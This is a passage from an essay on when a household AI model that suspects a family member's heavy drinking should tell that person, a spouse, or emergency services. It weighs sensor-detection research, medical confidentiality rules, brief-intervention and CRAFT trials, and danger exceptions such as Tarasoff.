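Suppose a correct message to Ben does 4 units of good and a false one does 1 unit of harm, since he can dismiss it after a moment's embarrassment. The threshold for telling him is then 1/5, or 20 percent. A correct message to Ana may also do 4 units of good, but a false one might do 6 units of harm, because she could come to distrust a husband who has done nothing wrong. The threshold for telling her is 6/10, or 60 percent. A finding that is 49 percent likely to be true therefore justifies telling Ben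 but not Ana. Over all 175 flags, messages to the people concerned would produce a net benefit of 250 units (85 × 4 − 90 × 1), while messages to their spouses would produce a net harm of 200 units (85 × 4 − 90 × 6).

This argument for telling Ben first doesn't depend on who owns the information, but its conclusion can change with different assumptions about how much harm each choice would do.

| Recipient and situation | B | C | Threshold | With a 49% finding |
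|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who shrugs off mistakes | 4 | 1 | 20% | Speak |
| Ben, if a false accusation would shake him badly | 4 | 5 | 56% | Stay silent |
| Ben, if he already knows and would gain little | 0.5 | 1 | 67% | Stay silent |
| Ana, on an ordinary evening | 4 | 6 | 60% | Stay silent |
| Ana, if Ben may be about to drive the children | 50 | 6 | 11% | Speak |

Only the ratio of C, the harm of a false message, to B, the benefit of a correct one, matters. At 49 percent, speaking is worthwhile as long as C is less than about 94 percent of B. The ratio can worsen with use, since after several false messages Ben may ignore a correct one. If a correct message would only make him drink more, B is negative and no degree of certainty justifies sending it.

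The formula is simple, but nobody has measured B and C for a household, and even p is hard to estimate. Kim and colleagues point out that the certainty of a finding from continuous sensing depends on the algorithm's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers may not yet know and which may vary from person to person.

### How well machines detect drinking

Most of the research is about whether a person is drunk now, not whether he drinks harmfully. Even a perfect detector of drunkenness would not settle how many drunk evenings amount to a problem.

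People are poor at hearing whether a speaker is drunk. In *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2011) had 79 listeners judge recordings, half of which were of drunk speakers. The listeners averaged 55.8 percent, barely better than guessing, and the best of them reached 70 percent. The researchers' software scored 66.6 percent.

Later studies of the same collection of German recordings have improved on that only under narrow conditions. Bonela, He and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based Deep Learning Algorithm to Identify Alcohol Inebriation (ADLAIA)*, used 12-second clips from 162 speakers and reached 68 percent accuracy in detecting blood alcohol of 0.05 percent or more. Cesarini and Costantini (2025), in *Frequency-based Pre-processing for Reducing the Effect of Sex in Machine-Learning Voice Analysis*, reached 82 percent with the same number of speakers. They used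 a single tongue twister, recorded through a headset microphone, and altered the women's recordings to resemble men's. Without that alteration, their best model reached 76 percent.

An experiment by Brian Suffoletto and colleagues, summarised in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Detection of Alcohol Intoxication Using Voice Features*, produced a much higher figure, 97.5 percent. Twenty people read tongue twisters to a phone one or two feet away, and the software compared each recording with the same person's sober voice. According to PsyPost's *Scientists develop method to identify drunk individuals by analyzing their voice* (2024), the speakers were cooperating, and the result might not hold for people trying to hide their drinking. Ben would be harder to judge because he is mumbling at the lights from across the kitchen.

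Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) tested phrases closer to Ben's in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*. They recorded 18 drivers reading set phrases, including commands to a voice assistant, while sober and again about half an hour after drinking enough to exceed the US driving limit. The best version of the software was right 61 percent of the time on drivers whose voices it had not trained on. Some drivers sounded clearly different after drinking, and others hardly changed. Subtracting each driver's sober baseline made little difference, so knowing how Ben normally sounds may help less than the tongue-twister experiment suggests. Greer and colleagues concluded that audio should not be used alone to detect impairment.

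Walking gives better results. Uche, Agu and colleagues (2025), in *DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework*, gave 121 people real alcohol and had them walk a 75-foot hospital corridor with a phone strapped to the waist. The software was 93 percent accurate. It detected 92 percent of the intoxicated samples and wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the sober ones.

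These figures are easier to compare at the same base rate, so the last column below assumes that Ben is drunk on one evening in ten. For the speech studies, it uses the reported accuracy as both sensitivity and specificity, which is a rough approximation.

| Study | People | Task | Reported accuracy | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greer and colleagues | 18 | Set phrases, unfamiliar speakers | 61% | 15% |
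| Bonela and colleagues | 162 | 12-second clips | 68% | 19% |
| Cesarini and Costantini | 162 | One tongue twister, headset | 82% | 33% |
| Uche and colleagues | 121 | Corridor walk, phone at waist | 93% | 59% |
| Center for Technology and Behavioral Health | 20 | Tongue twisters, own sober baseline | 97.5% | 81% |

If the thresholds of 20 and 60 percent are about right, a single flag from either detector in the top two rows would not justify telling even Ben. The corridor walk would justify telling Ben, but not quite Ana. Only the tongue-twister experiment would clear both thresholds, and its conditions least resemble those of a kitchen at midnight.

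Uche and colleagues had not tested their gait software on people whose normal walk resembles a drunken one, and they warn that fatigue, stress and minor injuries could cause errors. The software was also less accurate for people just under the driving limit. *Comprehensive Performance Comparison of Signal Processing Features in Machine Learning Classification* (Qi, Uche and Agu, 2025), another gait study, reports 84.9 percent accuracy, but its participants drank no alcohol and wore goggles that simulate drunkenness.

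An assistant can also be right that someone is impaired and wrong about the cause. In *Discriminating Between Marijuana and Alcohol Gait Impairments Using Tile CNN*, Li, Uche and colleagues (2025) trained software that told marijuana from alcohol by gait with 94.6 percent accuracy. Its choices did not include a bad knee or a sleepless night, which can also change how someone walks.

To reduce false alarms, Uche and colleagues suggest waiting until three to five consecutive stretches of walking look intoxicated, or until the software's confidence reaches 95 percent. They add that the setting should depend on how harmful mistakes would be, as in the formula above. The system in *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (2026), which used data from 25 riders on 141 rides, similarly sounds an alarm only once enough evidence has built up. Waiting can prevent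 false alarms caused by a stumble, but not those caused by a limp, because a limp persists.

### Signs of memory loss

The published figures relevant to Ben's mother look better than the evidence behind them. Matias, Prociów and colleagues (2026), in *Passive digital health technologies for Alzheimer’s disease screening and diagnosis*, reviewed 30 studies with a median of 87 participants. Among the 19 that reported performance, median accuracy, sensitivity and specificity all fell between 80 and 90 percent. But in these studies, researchers tested their models on portions of their own data rather than on separate groups of people, which tends to overstate how well a model performs.

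The share of flags that are right also depends on how common the condition is. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* (Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 6 and 20 percent of people aged 60 to 89 have mild cognitive impairment. At a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent, between 27 and 59 percent of flags would be right. That could justify gently raising the matter with her if she would want to hear it and could use the information, but by Ana's threshold it would not justify telling the rest of the family.

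Home sensors have also produced weaker results. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* describes a two-month study of 49 older people in which those with mild impairment moved less, slept worse and forgot their medicines more often than the others, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Moon and colleagues are following a larger group in Singapore. By June 2025 they had enrolled 138 of a planned 200 people but had not begun the full analysis.

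### Brake lights and brown bears

The Hindustan Times article on mistaken camera alerts describes a woman in Houston who was at work when her camera reported that the neighbour's house was on fire. It had mistaken the brake lights of the neighbour's car for flames, and the same false alarm kept recurring. The camera also mistook a reflection in the window for a tornado. The Florida woman whom a camera mistook for a bear got another alert about an apparent intruder, which was her niece's reflection in a glass door. When she stood up quickly on her porch, the system reported a person jumping from a roof.

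These anecdotes can't show how often the alerts go wrong. Wyze's co-founder told the reporter that the descriptions are usually accurate and are improving with customers' responses. But the stories show how much depends on who receives the alert. The woman on the porch knew at once that she hadn't jumped off anything, while a husband reading the same alert at the office would have been frightened for several minutes. The woman in Houston could at least play the video, but no clip would settle whether Ben drinks too much.

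### What Ben's answer is worth

Ben can often supply what the sensors missed. Perhaps he has a new medicine, or his brother stayed for a fortnight and drank the wine. A breath sensor, if the house had one, might have detected alcohol from mouthwash. He can give the right explanation only if he knows what the assistant noticed, so the message should mention the failed commands and the late-night bottles, not just say that he seems to be drinking more.

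An innocent explanation that the assistant can verify may greatly lower the probability that a flag is correct. Suppose the shopping history shows that Ben ordered a sedating allergy medicine in the week the slurring began. If 4 of the 85 correctly flagged drinkers had a similar explanation, compared with 36 of the 90 people flagged by mistake, the probability would drop from 49 to 10 percent. That is below even Ben's threshold, so the assistant should let the matter go.

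A bare denial is much weaker evidence, because people who drink too much often deny it. Suppose 68 of the 85 drinkers deny it, as do 81 of the 90 others. Then 46 percent of the people who deny it are drinking harmfully, so a denial lowers the estimate by only three points. For a condition that people have no reason to hide, such as a sore knee, perhaps only 17 of the 85 who had it would deny it, and a denial would lower the probability to 17 percent.

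If Ben confirms the finding, it becomes nearly certain and passes Ana's threshold of 60 percent. An assistant that followed only the formula would then tell Ana because Ben was honest, whereas a denial would have kept the matter private. People would soon learn to deny everything, making their answers even less reliable. Outside an emergency, Ben's answer should therefore not count towards the case for telling Ana. The formula can rule out telling her when the evidence is weak, but even when the evidence is strong, it can't settle whether the decision is Ben's.

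### The wrong adult

Suppose Ana is the one who has been drinking, and the assistant mistakes her slurred commands for her husband Ben's. It waits until Ben is alone and tells him that he seems to be drinking more. Ben knows he isn't, and his mother is in bed by nine, so he soon works out that it is Ana. He tells the assistant it is wrong, but Ana has already lost the chance to hear first and to decide who else knows.

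The danger is greater than it looks because most of the signs don't identify anyone. The wine orders come from a household account and anyone could have clinked the bottle, so the whole finding may depend on matching a few late-night commands to a voice. In *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a paper on filtering speech out of recordings made in assisted living, voice-matching software had an equal error rate of 27.5 percent when two people talked at once. This means that at one setting, it accepted the wrong voice 27.5 percent of the time and rejected the right one just as often. Someone speaking alone at midnight should be easier to match, though alcohol may make them sound less like themselves.

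Moon and colleagues note that most earlier studies of home sensors were restricted to people who lived alone, so the research offers little reassurance about shared homes. One study in the review of passive sensors compared 129 single-person homes with 52 couples' homes and found that living together changed the activity measures, including time out of the house and use of the rooms.

To include this error in the invented example, suppose that revealing one spouse's drinking to the other does 6 units of harm. If the assistant names the right adult for 90 percent of the 85 true findings, the net gain from private messages falls from 250 to 165. If it is right less than about 71 percent of the time, the messages do more harm than good. The assistant therefore needs to be sure enough about which adult it noticed as well as about what it noticed. Asking Ben whether the voice was his wouldn't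 solve the problem, because he would learn from the question that somebody was slurring. If the assistant can't tell which adult it heard, it can't safely tell anyone first, so it should say nothing unless someone is in danger.

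## Does telling the person first get people help?

Doctors in the UK follow something close to the person-first rule. Their regulator, the General Medical Council, expects them to ask a patient before sharing the patient's information, and usually to accept a refusal. American family therapists have a similar rule about secrets between spouses. But a profession can follow a rule that doesn't help its patients, so the claim that telling people first gets them help needs separate evidence.

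### What doctors may tell a patient's family

The GMC's *Disclosing patients’ personal information* starts from consent, which may be explicit or implied. Implied consent mostly covers sharing among the people looking after the patient. The MDU, which advises doctors, says that talking to family members about a patient's diagnosis or care needs consent.

The GMC also gives examples of when a doctor need not ask. Most of them have a counterpart in Ana's house.

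| Reason for not asking the patient | Counterpart at home |
|---|---|
| The law requires the disclosure | A court orders the maker to hand over recordings |
| A suitable person has already obtained consent | Ben agreed in January that his brother should hear |
| The patient lacks the capacity to decide | Ben's mother, on some matters |
| Asking would put someone at risk of serious harm | The detected person is violent and would blame his wife |
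| Asking would undermine the purpose, for example by hampering the detection of a serious crime | The detected person would destroy the evidence |
| There is no time | Ben has collapsed and isn't answering |
| The records are too many or too old, or the patients too hard to trace | None, since Ben is in the next room |
| The doctor has already decided to disclose in the public interest | The assistant will warn Ana about the school run whatever Ben replies |

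A patient who is asked to consent to disclosure may also refuse. Under the GMC's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, a doctor should usually abide by that refusal even if it leaves the patient, but nobody else, at risk of death or serious harm. The doctor should ask about the patient's reasons, explain the risks and offer to put them in touch with people who can help, because adults who turn down help at first may change their minds. The GMC lets doctors disclose without consent if other people are at risk, for example when a patient is unfit to drive. Before disclosing, the doctor has to weigh the danger to others against the harm disclosure would do, including the chance that the patient will avoid treatment afterwards and that other people will trust doctors less.

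Even a patient who cannot stop a disclosure is usually told about it first. A doctor who has already decided to disclose should not ask for consent as a formality, but should tell the patient beforehand unless that is unsafe or impracticable. The MDU's example of a justified disclosure is a patient who has blackouts and keeps driving despite advice not to, so someone has already spoken to the patient. In this system, danger overrides the patient's control over disclosure more readily than it overrides the practice of telling the patient first. The arguments for the person-first rule led to the same conclusion.

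The GMC's *Confidentiality* tells doctors to establish with the patient, preferably early, what they may share, with whom and in what circumstances. In effect, the patient chooses a nominated contact. It also says that when a worried relative approaches them, doctors should not refuse to listen on grounds of confidentiality, but should take care not to confirm or deny the relative's suspicions, and should warn the relative that the patient may have to be told what they said. An assistant could treat Ana the same way if she told it that Ben was drinking too much.

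### Secrets within a couple

A couples therapist faces a harder confidentiality problem than a doctor who knows about Ben's drinking but may never meet Ana, because the therapist treats both of them, much as the assistant serves both. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's *Code of Ethics* (2015) bars therapists in couple or family treatment from revealing one person's confidences to the others without that person's prior written permission. It also bars them from letting anyone see the couple's records without written authorisation from each competent adult. The second rule would change more for Ana and Ben, since Ana can currently open the voice log with her own password.

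Some counsellors do the opposite. The textbook chapter *Ethical Considerations* describes a "no-secrets policy", under which the counsellor may have to share anything significant that one partner says privately if it bears on the couple's goals. A husband who mentions his drinking in the corridor would expect it to come up in the next session. Under both approaches, the couple learn the terms before either of them confides anything. The AAMFT code, for instance, requires therapists to explain the limits of confidentiality at the outset.

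### Where the comparison fails

The GMC argues that medical confidentiality benefits everyone because it encourages people to seek advice and treatment. Ben, however, has not confided in the assistant, so telling Ana about the wine would not betray someone who had come to it for advice. He might start avoiding the kitchen speaker, but that would be a smaller loss than if he avoided his doctor.

An assistant also holds no licence. A doctor who discloses without consent has to record the reasons and, where practicable, consult an independent adviser first. A therapist who breaks the AAMFT code can lose membership of the association. If an assistant misjudges a case, no professional can be struck off, and any comparable discipline would have to fall on its maker. The GMC asks doctors to weigh six considerations before they override a patient, and it can do so because a named person will have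 to defend the result.

The third difference is that the assistant cannot examine anyone. A doctor who suspects heavy drinking can ask how much the patient drinks, look for signs of liver disease, order a blood test and refer the patient to a clinic. A doctor has also usually seen a patient before deciding that they are unfit to drive. The assistant has only its finding, which in the invented example was 49 percent likely to be true. This strengthens the case for asking Ben and makes every exception harder to use.

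A patient in a clinic hears first largely because the patient is the one sitting there. The rules on consent govern what happens next, so they are more a precedent for giving people control than for telling them first. But they give that control to people who are dealing with an accountable professional, and Ben doesn't have one.

### What brief advice does to drinking

The closest thing researchers have tested to a private word with Ben is a brief intervention, in which a doctor or nurse gives someone feedback on their drinking, explains the risks and helps them plan to cut down. It takes at most five sessions and less than an hour in total. The patients came in about something else, such as a bad knee or a cough, and were asked about their drinking, so they are more like Ben than patients at an alcohol clinic are.

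Kaner, Beyer and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations*, reviewed 69 randomised trials with 33,642 participants and pooled 34 of the trials in their main analysis. A year later, people who had received a brief intervention were drinking 20 grams of alcohol a week less than people who had received little or nothing (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 28 grams). Participants had started at an average of 244 grams a week, so the difference was about 8 percent, or roughly a pint of beer. Many would still have been drinking at a hazardous level.

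The other outcomes changed even less. The advice prevented about four binges and seven drinking days a year, and it made almost no difference to how much people drank on the days they drank. If Ana is afraid that Ben will be very drunk on a particular evening, knowing that he might drink a pint less a week on average won't reassure her much.

These results apply to hazardous and harmful drinkers, whose drinking endangers their health or is already damaging it. Kaner and colleagues state that the results do not apply to people who are dependent on alcohol. The assistant cannot reliably tell from bottles and garbled commands which group Ben is in. If he is dependent, he may need treatment, and a trial in which people drank slightly less does not show that a message would lead him to get it.

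Longer conversations worked no better than shorter ones, and plain advice did at least as well as counselling, which is encouraging for anyone designing a short message. A British trial, the Screening and Intervention Programme for Sensible drinking (SIPS), tested this directly. Researchers randomly assigned 29 general practices to give risky drinkers a leaflet, five minutes of structured advice or 20 minutes of counselling (Kaner, Drummond and colleagues, 2012, *Screening and brief alcohol intervention in routine primary care in the UK*). The leaflet came with simple feedback, according to *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*. Hazardous and harmful drinking fell in all three groups, and neither the advice nor the counselling made people significantly more likely than the leaflet to score below the threshold for risky drinking.

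Every group in SIPS received some form of help, so the trial can't show that feedback and a leaflet caused the fall in drinking. Kaner and colleagues found that drinking dropped in the comparison groups of many trials, and they offer two possible explanations. Being questioned about alcohol may prompt people to cut down. Or the drop may be regression to the mean, in which people who are drinking unusually heavily when a researcher meets them tend to return to their usual level whatever anyone does.

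The second possibility matters a lot for an assistant that speaks up after six unusual weeks, because Ben may have had a bad patch at work that is about to end. A maker who only counted how many customers drank less after a message would credit the message with recoveries that would have happened anyway. To measure the message's effect, the maker would need a comparison group of people who got no message.

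### Can software give the advice?

Kaner and colleagues left digital interventions out of their review. Beyer, Lynch and Kaner (2018), in *Brief Interventions in Primary Care*, compared the evidence on digital interventions with the evidence on those delivered by practitioners. In 57 trials with 34,390 participants, digital interventions also reduced drinking significantly compared with controls. In five further comparisons, researchers tested software directly against a practitioner and found no evidence that the outcomes differed.

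That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the five trials had only 390 participants in total. Measuring a difference of 20 grams to within 8 grams either way took more than 15,000 people. Trials with a few hundred people could easily miss a difference that size between a nurse and an app.

Ben also hasn't consented to questions about drinking, as someone using an app in an alcohol trial has. If the kitchen speaker raises the subject unprompted, he may react first to the fact that it was listening. The digital trials make it plausible that a machine can deliver useful feedback, but they don't show how people respond when a machine gives them feedback they didn't ask for.

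Any effect the message has may not last. *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included*, a review of reviews, reports one analysis of brief advice in emergency departments in which the effect shrank from 0.15 standard deviations in the first five months to 0.10 at six months and 0.06 at a year, when the confidence interval included no effect. Mun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found in *Brief Alcohol Interventions are Effective through 6 Months* that advice to college students also worked for six months. *Patient-level interventions to reduce alcohol-related harms in low- and middle-income countries* reports seemingly better results, with most of its 24 trials of brief interventions improving at least one drinking outcome, but a trial that measures several outcomes is more likely to show an improvement in at least one.

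Newer trials tend to find smaller effects than older ones. Kaner and colleagues suggest that this is partly because recent studies recruited lighter drinkers, who averaged 181 grams of alcohol a week compared with 313 in older studies, and partly because their comparison groups more often received some information about alcohol. If so, the advice hasn't become worse. But if Ben has already seen a dozen warnings about drinking, one more from the speaker may add little.

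Only five of the 69 trials reported on adverse effects, and in one of those the intervention increased binge drinking among women. Because harms are poorly documented and the average benefit is modest, the assistant may need to be surer before it sends a message. The 20 percent threshold for telling Ben applies only if a correct message does four times as much good as a false one does harm. If the good and the harm are about equal, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and the 49 percent finding no longer justifies a message.

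So telling a drinker about his drinking does some good on average, and it doesn't take long. These trials compared brief advice with minimal advice or longer counselling, and none compared telling the drinker first with telling his wife first. They support telling Ben, but they can't show that he should hear before Ana or decide whether she hears at all.

### The drinker who refuses help

Many people who are told about their drinking do nothing about it. *The Community Reinforcement Approach: An Update of the Evidence* notes that even people who seek treatment may take 6 to 10 years to do so after they start using drugs. Community reinforcement and family training (CRAFT) is a method for people who refuse treatment, and it starts with someone other than the person who is drinking or using drugs.

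The therapist works with a spouse or another relative while the drinker stays at home. *The Community-Reinforcement Approach* explains that the first aim is to remove things that accidentally reward drinking and to reward sobriety instead. Ana might stop making excuses to Ben's boss on the mornings after he drinks, and plan something he enjoys for evenings when he is sober. The therapist also prepares her to offer help when he may be open to it, so that she has a clinic's number ready on the day he admits he feels terrible.

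Miller, Meyers and Tonigan (1999), in *Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems*, tested the method on 130 concerned relatives and friends of problem drinkers. They randomly offered each of them one of three kinds of counselling:

- CRAFT.
- The Johnson intervention, in which family, friends and colleagues gather to confront the drinker and persuade him to accept treatment.
- Counselling that encouraged the relative to join Al-Anon, a fellowship for the families of problem drinkers.

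In the CRAFT group, 64 percent got the drinker into treatment, after an average of four to five sessions. *The Community-Reinforcement Approach* describes the rates for the other two methods as significantly lower but doesn't give them. Avoid Rehab's *CRAFT*, a web page that promotes the method and is a weaker source, puts them at 30 percent for the Johnson intervention and 13 percent for the Al-Anon counselling. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 28 drinkers entered treatment through CRAFT, 13 through the Johnson intervention and 6 through the Al-Anon counselling.

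Later rates of treatment entry have ranged from about 20 to 86 percent, according to *‘Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support’*, a study of parents of young adults with substance problems. Across the trials, CRAFT was still about twice as effective as the approaches it was compared with. The amount of support seems to matter. Programmes that gave relatives both individual and group sessions had the highest rates, at 77 and 86 percent, while relatives who worked through a book on their own got between 13 and 40 percent of people into treatment. *Community Reinforcement Approach and Family Training (CRAFT)* (2025), a handbook chapter, therefore warns that the results have to be read in context.

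CRAFT also helps the relatives. Its first goal is to improve their quality of life, and according to the study of parents, it leads to better mental health and relationships for those who take part. Ana could benefit even if Ben never goes to a clinic.

### Does CRAFT count against the rule?

CRAFT appears to count against the person-first rule, because the rule lets Ben keep Ana out, while CRAFT gets refusing drinkers into treatment by bringing in someone like Ana. The trials of brief advice don't answer this objection, because they measured a different outcome in different people. Their figure of 20 grams a week refers to how much people drank, and those people had not refused anything and mostly were not dependent. The 64 percent in the CRAFT trial is the share of people who entered treatment after having refused it. CRAFT has done better than a confrontation and Al-Anon counselling, but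 Miller, Meyers and Tonigan did not compare it with a private message to the drinker.

The two approaches seem compatible because they apply at different times. Ben hasn't refused help, since nobody has offered him any. The assistant can speak to him first, which takes little effort and may be enough. CRAFT applies only if he dismisses what it says and keeps drinking, and the question then is whether he should still be able to keep Ana from knowing.

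Often Ana will know already, since people who sign up for CRAFT have noticed the problem and are worried about it. NREPP's *Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)* explains that the program's developers relied on this, believing that relatives often know a lot about a person's drinking or drug use and can play a powerful part in getting them into treatment. If Ana has watched Ben stumble to bed for six weeks, she can call a CRAFT therapist without the assistant telling her anything. The rule restricts only what the assistant tells her, so in this case CRAFT does not count against it.

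If Ana says she is worried about her husband's drinking, the assistant can still help her without revealing what it has noticed about Ben. It can follow the GMC's approach to relatives, listen to her, and tell her that CRAFT exists. It would have to give the same answer to someone whose husband never drinks, because a more sympathetic reply to Ana would confirm her suspicion.

If Ana doesn't know about the drinking, the rule does conflict with getting her husband help. She can't look for help with a problem she hasn't noticed, and a husband who hides his drinking well probably also wants it kept from her. The rule then prevents an approach through Ana that might have worked. It's hard to say how often it would have worked, because the trials recruited relatives who were concerned enough to come forward, and gave them several hours of coaching. They didn't test what happens when a wife with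 no suspicions gets an alert on her phone.

The alert would probably achieve much less, because it comes without a therapist, and even relatives who had a whole workbook to guide them did worse than those who had sessions. Ana's natural response would be to confront Ben that evening. That is closer to the Johnson intervention than to CRAFT, and she would lack the preparation that families in the trial received. An assistant that did tell Ana should therefore at least put her in touch with someone who could coach her before she spoke to Ben.

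*Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training*, a Danish study, looked at whether relatives in CRAFT had told the drinker that they were getting help. Drinkers who knew had 2.29 times the odds of entering treatment compared with those who didn't, with a confidence interval of 1.13 to 4.63. For example, if 30 percent of the uninformed drinkers had entered treatment, about 50 percent of the informed ones would have. The kind of relationship, how often the two met and the relative's own drinking were not associated with treatment.

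Nobody assigned the relatives to tell or to keep quiet, so the result may only mean that a woman who can tell her husband she is seeing someone about his drinking already has a better marriage. But it doesn't support the idea that seeking help through family requires secrecy. If the assistant ever does bring Ana in, Ben should know that it has.

Relatives may also help once treatment begins. The Recovery Research Institute's *Involving family members in substance use disorder treatment can enhance patient outcomes* summarises a meta-analysis that compared therapy involving a partner or relative with individual therapy. Patients in such therapy know that their partner is taking part. The assistant therefore has good reason to tell Ben that people often do better with a partner's help and to ask whether he would like Ana involved. If he says no, it can ask again in a few weeks, as a doctor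 would.

### "I'll tell her myself"

Suppose Ben agrees that Ana ought to know. Somebody still has to tell her, and the obvious person is Ben. Medicine has two long-standing practices in which one patient's result matters to other people and the patient often has to tell them.

The first is cascade genetic testing. When a clinic finds a harmful mutation in one person, it tries to reach the relatives who may share it, then the relatives of those who test positive, and so on. The clinic can leave the patient to tell the relatives, give the patient a letter to pass on or, with permission, write to the relatives itself.

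If the patient refuses, British doctors have to balance their duty to the patient against protecting someone else from serious harm. BSGM's *What do I need to know about the sharing of genetic information?* says that under GMC guidance, a doctor who warns the relatives should not say who the patient is, a condition the GMC does not attach to other disclosures. FICM's *Disclosure of genetic information to a relative without a patient’s consent* summarises a High Court ruling that a woman was owed a duty to weigh her interest in knowing her genetic risk against her father's confidentiality and the public interest in maintaining it. The court stressed that this was not a general duty to inform relatives.

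Outright refusal appears to be rare in British genetics clinics. More often, clinicians don't know whether the patient has told anyone. The same problem is likely with Ben. He may say that he will talk to Ana, mean it, and then put it off for two months while he waits for a better evening. If the assistant did nothing more after he answered, it would respect his decision but not help him act on it. The assistant could offer to help him choose the words, or to tell her for him, and it could ask a week later how the conversation went.

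When a clinic contacts relatives directly, it removes the step where a message is most likely to stall. Researchers usually judge the result by uptake, the share of relatives who go on to have the test. Uptake is a poor guide to Ana's situation because she has no test to take. Even a large rise in uptake after letters from a clinic would show only that direct messages arrive and that people act on them when the next step is clear, not that Ben would drink less or that the marriage would survive the news.

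### Deadlines

The second practice is partner notification, in which the sexual partners of someone with an infection learn that they may have caught it. Clinics arrange this in three ways, and each can be adapted to Ana's household.

| Arrangement | At the clinic | In Ana's house |
|---|---|---|
| Patient referral | The patient tells the partners | Ben tells Ana |
| Provider referral | The clinic tells the partners | The assistant tells Ana |
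| Contract referral | The patient agrees to tell them by a certain date, and the clinic does it if the patient has not | Ben agrees to tell Ana by Friday, and the assistant tells her on Saturday if he has not |

Contract referral is the most interesting of these for the person-first rule because it preserves most of the rule's purpose. Ben hears first, has time to prepare and can tell Ana in his own way, but he can't put it off indefinitely.

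Whether a deadline helps depends on how many people still agree when there is one. In a hypothetical example, an assistant speaks privately to 100 drinkers, and 60 agree that their spouse should know. Without a deadline, 35 of them have told their spouse a month later. If all 60 would also accept a deadline, contract referral would raise the number of informed spouses from 35 to 60. But some people will agree only because they can still put it off. If 20 of the 60 refuse a deadline, 40 spouses find out, a gain of only five. If 30 refuse, only 30 spouses find out, fewer than without a deadline.

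It also matters whether Ben can cancel the deadline. If he can call it off on Friday afternoon, it is a fairly strong reminder, and he stays in control. If he can't, he has made a binding promise, perhaps on a morning when he was hungover and full of regret. If the assistant sets the deadline without asking him, it isn't a contract, and it needs the same justification as any other override.

Ben is in a weaker position than the clinic's patient in one respect. A clinic generally needs the patient to name his partners, and a patient who distrusts it can withhold their names, which gives clinics a reason to be trustworthy. Ben can't protect himself this way because the assistant already knows who his wife is and has her phone number. Any limit on what the assistant does has to come from its design.

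The warning also has a different purpose. A sexual partner is told about an infection so that she can get tested and treated, not to change the patient's behaviour. The closest equivalent in Ana's house is therefore a warning that she or the children can act on, rather than "Ben is drinking too much". For example, Ben might agree to tell Ana by Friday that he shouldn't be doing the school run at the moment, and the assistant would tell her if he didn't. This would protect his daughter from the following Monday, but it wouldn't help if he were planning to drive her tomorrow morning.

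## What danger justifies telling someone else without the person's agreement?

A promise to tell Ana by Friday does no good if Ben is drunk on Tuesday and about to drive his daughter somewhere. The person-first rule therefore has an exception for imminent danger. Deciding whether a danger qualifies takes several judgements, and a maker could get any of them wrong, so it helps to separate them into four tests:

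1. How severe is the harm, and who would suffer it?
2. How likely is it?
3. How soon would it happen?
4. Would telling another person prevent it?

In the formula for deciding when to speak, a worse harm raises the benefit of a correct message and so lowers the probability the assistant needs. If preventing a killing did 1,000 times as much good as a false report does harm, the threshold would be 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. An assistant that reported people at that threshold would report 1,000 innocent people for every guilty one. The police would soon stop responding, and families would unplug their speakers. A maker therefore also needs to set a minimum likelihood for reporting, however terrible the harm.

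Timing determines whether a private message could work before the assistant tells anyone else. If the danger is a week away, the assistant can talk to Ben and see what he does. The last test determines whom the assistant should tell. Ben's employer can't stop him from driving on a Sunday, so the danger of his driving that day doesn't justify telling the employer, however serious it is.

### Ben on the floor, Ben at the door

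| Test | Ben is unconscious after drinking | Ben picks up the car keys with his daughter beside him | Ben drinks heavily for months and won't tell Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | He could die | He, his daughter or a stranger could die | Damage to his health, and perhaps danger to the children |
| Likelihood | Unclear until someone checks on him | Depends on whether he is drunk and really leaving | High for his health, unclear for the children |
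| How soon | Minutes | Minutes | No particular day |
| Would telling help? | Yes, if Ana or an ambulance can reach him | Yes, if Ana is at home | Perhaps, if she has support |

The case is easiest when Ben is unconscious, because he can neither agree nor refuse. He may have told the assistant in spring not to discuss his drinking with Ana, but he wasn't refusing to be rescued. The assistant should still speak to him first, because that is the quickest way to get evidence of whether he is conscious. Suppose that on 100 nights it hears a thud in the kitchen and then silence. On 10 of those nights Ben is unconscious, and on the other 90 he has dropped something and gone to bed, or is dozing in a chair. If the assistant asks loudly whether he is all right, he answers on 72 of those 90 nights and on none of the 10. He is therefore unconscious on 10 of the 28 nights when he doesn't answer. Getting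 no answer raises the probability that he is unconscious from 10 to 36 percent, and asking prevents 72 false alarms.

In the car keys example, a warning to Ana is correct only if Ben is drunk and about to drive. The assistant can't establish either from six weeks of wine orders. Suppose that one evening he is 60 percent likely to be drunk and, if he is, 50 percent likely to be leaving rather than moving the keys off the counter. The warning then has a 30 percent chance of being correct, well above the 11 percent threshold calculated earlier for telling Ana when the children may be in the car. The next morning Ben is certain to do the school run but perhaps only 8 percent likely to still be over the limit. That is below the threshold, so the assistant should raise it with Ben alone.

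Even when the warning passes all four tests, Ana doesn't need the whole finding. The assistant could say "Please come to the hall, Ben shouldn't drive" without mentioning the previous six weeks. It could also offer Ben a taxi, which might make the warning unnecessary. If Ana is away and Ben drives off drunk with his daughter, the police may be the only people who can stop the car, and calling them would pass all four tests.

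### What the law lets doctors and therapists disclose

The best-known legal model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may include warning them.

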